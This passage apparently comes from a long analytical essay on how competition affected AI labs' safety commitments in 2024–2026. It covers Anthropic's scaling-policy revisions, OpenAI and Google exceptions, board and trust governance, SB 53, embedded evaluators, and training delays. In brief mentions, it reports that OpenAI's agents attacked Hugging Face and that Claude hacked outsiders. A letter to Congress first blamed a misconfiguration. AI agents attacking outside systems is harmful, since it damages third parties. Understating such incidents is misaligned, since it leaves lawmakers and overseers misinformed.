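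The company also loosened smaller requirements. In 2024 it extended the time allowed between rounds of safety tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring its third safety level to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time. Anthropic had a defensible reason for each change, and each made the policy easier to comply with.

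Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further:

| | Before | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment, unless the exception applies | No general commitment to pause |
| Theft of models by state-backed hackers | Anthropic commits to guard against it at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has brought the risk down to an acceptable level | No such requirement at this level |
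| Public reporting | Mostly reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using and met some of its new, nonbinding goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. That is mildly encouraging, but the company sets these goals itself and judges whether it has met them.

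Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor at the same level can make a strong case that its models are safe. The promise covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. In either situation, Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting. The policy includes no such promise for a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation the "right people" argument is about.

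### Whether competition was the reason

Anthropic's leaders said that competition was part of the reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense "to make unilateral commitments, if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The policy gives the same reason, saying that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

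In its announcement, Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that its tests often gave no clear answer. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. The company also cited a RAND report's judgment that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

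But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that the company could meet the security requirements in that time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by doing something equally drastic. He thought such a pause would look like crying wolf if Anthropic couldn't prove the danger. The old policy also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would have such serious consequences.

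His account makes it less likely that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of pressure from the Pentagon. That same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or risk losing its government contract. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* presents the timing as suspicious. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and dropping the promise would not have satisfied the Pentagon, which objected to different limits.

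Competition is harder to rule out. A pause of several years was unacceptable largely because rivals would have used the time to overtake Anthropic, and a company without rivals could have kept its word. The critics' prediction therefore came true for Anthropic's promises about future models, but not for its safeguards on existing models.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest admission to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust commitments from any company. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic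 always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

### Exceptions at OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception to its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The exception allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had adopted its broader exception six months earlier, so such exceptions spread through the industry along with safeguards.

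Such exceptions can each be reasonable and still greatly weaken safeguards when combined. Suppose that three companies' safeguards stop 95, 90 and 60 percent of dangerous requests, and that each of the two more careful companies lets its rate fall to 10 points above that of the next company down. The middle company drops from 90 percent to 70, and then the leader drops from 95 to 80. Both have kept their word and are still safer than the company below them, but both have weakened their safeguards because the least careful company's were weak. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this if OpenAI judged it strictly.

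DeepMind's founders made a ban on weapons work a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. Four years later, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That summer, according to NDTV, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Google signed despite the protest, described earlier, by 600 of its employees against giving in to the Pentagon.

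Anthropic took the same kind of contract but set two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and kept them when Hegseth's deadline came. The Pentagon could press hard because it had three other suppliers, but this competition did not determine how each company would respond. Military contracts are good evidence of whether a company keeps its stated limits when a customer can go elsewhere, but a poor guide to how it would handle a model it might lose control of.

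### Boards, trusts and nonprofits

Some founders foresaw that executives would be tempted to revise their promises, and tried to give someone else the final say.

OpenAI was controlled by the board of a nonprofit, whose duty was to the mission and not to investors. When the board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to remove him, but the staff could take most of the company's value with them if they left. Many also had a financial stake in the outcome, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The directors had complained about Altman's honesty, not about a particular dangerous model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how a dispute over safety would go. But a board that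 tried to stop a profitable training run could expect the same resistance.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept its control mainly because these officials could enforce charity law. Under the deal completed in October 2025, the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and can appoint and remove its directors, but investors' profits are no longer capped. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, which made the nonprofit a weak check on the company.

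DeepMind tried for years to win a more independent legal status within Google. The talks ended in 2021 without success.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The closest thing to a public test of the Trust was version 3 of the scaling policy, on which the board had to consult the trustees but did not need their agreement. The directors approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of *TIME*'s report. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't mention what the trustees advised.

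Later revisions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* expanded the Trust's role. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3 itself, both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk. This reasoning is the "right people" argument applied to a single model, and people with no shares in the company would have to accept it before Anthropic could rely on it. Still, the trustees would depend on the company for most of their evidence.

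### How scaling policies spread

Anthropic's best evidence for a race to the top is that other companies copied its scaling policy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies by February 2026.

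Imitation explains only part of this. In 2023 Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic, worked with METR to develop and pitch the basic idea, so the policy did not begin with one company setting an example. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks by the following February. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the February deadline. California, New York and the European Union have since made such documents compulsory for large developers.

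Most plausibly, Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI and gave governments something concrete to ask for, and governments' deadlines then led most of the other companies to follow. This is a real effect, but a company that ignored recruits and customers would have felt it only through governments.

A written policy is also easier to copy than the work behind it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its filters against chemical and biological weapons so hard to evade without the pressure of its own policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities. Anthropic says some companies have built similar filters, which is better evidence of a race to the top than the number of published frameworks.

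### Support for California's SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed it. Its main rivals didn't follow. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead, and Meta was setting up a political committee to support candidates friendly to the industry. OpenAI spoke well of the law after it passed. The law changed what rivals had to do, but Anthropic's endorsement had little visible effect on their positions. In his October exchange with Calvin, Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

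Support for regulation is also an unreliable sign of a careful developer. In 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, yet his company xAI gets some of the worst safety grades in the industry. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic said only that the amended version's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs.

Laws can also set a standard below what the leading company already does. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Nathan Calvin of Encode says is weaker than the company's scaling policy and has no binding rules on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company can write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says it separated the two to keep its main policy focused on the worst risks. A rival that matches only the legal document has not matched Anthropic's practice.

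### Embedded evaluators in practice

The promise of embedded evaluators has spread faster than any other practice. Amodei made it for Anthropic on September 12, 2026, and Altman made it for OpenAI the same day. This looks like plain imitation, since Altman took up a specific proposal.

But OpenAI was under heavy pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Coxon had resigned four days earlier. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that on the same Saturday, Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if it couldn't guarantee the model's safety. The article's title quotes Representative Ro Khanna's complaint about Amodei's proposals. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and the company had already let METR's investigators work in its offices in August. Amodei probably determined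 the form of OpenAI's promise, while the attack and the pressure from politicians motivated the company to make it.

The access itself has come more slowly. When METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. In 2026 METR's researchers could work inside the company for weeks. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz credits the companies for letting evaluators in but finds that they have not provided the full employee-like access they promised. He thinks such access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company, because it has trade secrets to protect.

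Anthropic has also narrowed employees' access to its risk reports. It used to promise all regular-clearance staff the complete text of each report. Since July 2026, it has promised the complete text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic says some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. An evaluator with only an ordinary employee's access could therefore miss some of the most important evidence.

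Competitive pressure had a quick effect on a public promise, but it has done less to improve the details of access, which recruits and customers can't easily compare.

### Calvin's list

The fullest argument over Anthropic's record took place in public in October 2026. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Calvin wrote on October 19 that Anthropic's answer to criticism of its leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done in the past year. Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions of his own. Mowshowitz reprints Amodei's reply and summarizes both sides.

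| Calvin's example | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, from before his call for pacing |
| Deals for $500 billion worth of computing power | Ordinary business, from before his call |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business, from before his call |
| Huge spending on computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, from before his call |
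| Dropping the promise to pause | Necessary for flexibility |
| A weaker framework for legal compliance | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming Claude's hacking of outsiders on a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals | Could have been handled better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| The leaked bill | Could have been handled better |

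The business decisions did not break any promise, but they are directly relevant to the objection that careful developers speed up the race. When they were made is a weak defense, because chips and computing power ordered before September will keep speeding up Anthropic's work for years.

The letter to Congress is the most troubling item for anyone who relies on Anthropic's account of itself. To its credit, the company later walked it back, but its first explanation was the one that made its models look safest. Lawmakers can learn from a developer's failures only if the developer reports them accurately.

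Amodei partly contradicted the comment about second place, since he accepts that the race to the top still works to some extent when a company is not in the lead. Anthropic therefore has less of a safety reason to stay in the lead than the comment implied.

### Amodei's list

Amodei said his nine decisions were commercially costly and had strong safety benefits. The alternative explanations in this table are possibilities, not established motives.

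| Decision | What it cost | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk | Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Customers in biomedical research | Fear of liability |
| Holding back Mythos from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Fear of liability or government action |
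| Asking for a government power to block models | Harsh public attacks | An essay commits the company to little |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms in February | Risk to a contract worth up to $200 million, and to other business | Popularity with staff and recruits |
| Supporting controls on chip exports to China | Friction with suppliers | The controls hold back Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Short-term revenue | Makes it harder for rivals to copy Claude |
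| Publishing long reports on its models' risks | Staff time, and material for critics | The law requires some disclosure |
| A 5 percent stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Stock | Generosity, which doesn't make a model safer |

The biology filters are the strongest evidence that Anthropic has stayed careful. Anthropic set them to let almost nothing dangerous through, so they also block a lot of harmless research. Amodei says that biologists joke about them and that competitors advertise their own looser rules. The filters put Anthropic at a constant commercial disadvantage, and a company that cared only about sales would have relaxed them. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the next strongest evidence, because the government had openly threatened retaliation. Its support for export controls is the weakest, since it would have a commercial reason to support them even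 if it had no concern about safety.

Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see. He doesn't think any of the decisions was a "nefarious scheme".

Neither list is a fair sample, because each man chose his own examples. A better test would be to name in advance the decisions a careful company should make over the next year, then count how many it made. Calvin's examples are mostly about speed and broken or weakened commitments, while Amodei's are mostly about misuse, China and public policy. None of Amodei's nine decisions slowed the training of a more capable model, so as of October his list contained no case in which Anthropic had given up capability because it might lose control of what it was building.

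### The delays to Mythos and to the next model

Holding back Mythos gave defenders time. Selected partners got access in April, about two months before the general release in June. Constantin reports that in early October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so those partners had a head start of about six months over the Chinese model. Amodei says the delay probably used up "a significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead, and it's hard to see how the company could have held back a finished product for four months without losing some of that lead.

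OpenAI also released Astra to a limited group of users at first. It may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had a more immediate reason, since its own agents had just attacked another company.

In November Anthropic finally slowed training too, putting off its next model for at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

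Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of the six to 12 months that he sees between American and Chinese models.

Anthropic would have wanted some of this work anyway for commercial reasons, because better security protects its trade secrets as well as its models from hackers. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent at $99 around the time of the announcement. A share price can rise for many reasons, but there is no sign that the delay cost the founders money.

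OpenAI had stopped first, pausing its training of Astra for two weeks. In September The Indian Express reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while it put new guardrails in place. This order of events doesn't fit a race to the top led by Anthropic. OpenAI stopped after its own agents had misbehaved, which suggests that it was responding to an accident rather than to years of Anthropic's example.

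No written promise caused either delay. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, and an April revision of the policy had stated that it was free to slow down. Companies will evidently stop voluntarily for a few weeks. But the old promise could have required Anthropic to stop for years, and neither company has yet accepted a delay long enough to put it clearly behind its rivals. Anthropic may extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it would be a harder test if a competitor had released a stronger model in the meantime.
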